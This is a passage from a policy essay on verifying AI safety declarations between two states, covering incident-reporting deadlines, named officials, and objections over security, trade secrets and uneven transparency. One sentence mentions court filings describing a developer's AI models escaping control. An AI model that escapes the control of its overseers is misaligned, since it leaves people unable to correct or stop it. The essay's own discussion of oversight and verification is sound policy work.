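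4. **Incidents.** Under the procedure dated 1 June, Company A tells our ministry of any incident listed in Annex 1 within 72 hours of discovering it, and we tell you within a further 24. Ms Farah, our duty officer, can confirm each alert and will send a list every 30 June, even if it is empty.
5. **Limits.** Annex 2, dated 1 July, lists what this declaration leaves out, including military models. Mr Grant, the deputy minister who signed it, can confirm the list.

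Country Y could check most of the second and third clauses from public records. The first depends on Dr Baker, who works for the government making the declaration, so Country Y should ask to send someone to read the log with her. The fourth sets deadlines that Country Y can compare with its own records if an incident reaches its computers. The fifth identifies where Country Y should not treat silence as reassuring.

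Naming individuals may make them targets for foreign intelligence services. The governments could exchange the names in confidence and publish only the offices they hold. Country Y would still have someone to question, and Country X would find it awkward to explain why that person had suddenly become unavailable.

### Objections from security, trade secrets and unequal openness

A precise declaration creates a security risk because a rival can learn from it how dangerous a model is, and perhaps how to misuse it. States can remove much of this risk by exchanging dates, versions and pass marks but withholding test questions and successful attacks. They can also commit to a document now and reveal its contents later. Some results are harder to handle because they are themselves military secrets, such as how well a model breaks into computers. A declaration limited to civilian products would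 omit what a rival may fear most, the same model used by an army without safeguards.

Companies will also say that a foreign government might pass their secrets to competitors. A similar worry led Anthropic to redact parts of METR's report. According to Huxiu, American agencies accused six Chinese companies in September of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Developers could fear that test access would provide more answers to train on.

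Brundage and colleagues suggest showing sensitive material on site to only part of an audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. But a company can sue an auditor who leaks, and is unlikely to win a suit against a foreign government, so the suggestion works better for an independent auditor acceptable to both states than for a government's own inspectors. Tests could be run in a secure enclave that releases only a total score, which would give the other side very little to copy.

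Finally, openness differs between countries. American developers publish long system cards, and journalists, courts and state attorneys general expose their failures. A Chinese official can read about OpenAI's losses of control in a California court filing. An American official has no comparable source on Chinese developers, many of which publish few safety results. As a result, honest reporting can make a country look more dangerous than one that reports nothing.

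American testers can download DeepSeek's models, but Chinese testers can't download GPT-6 Astra, so the imbalance isn't all in one direction. An exchange could account for this by trading different things, such as Chinese test records for supervised access to an American model. Openness also helps a country by making its declarations riskier to falsify, which gives a rival more reason to believe them.
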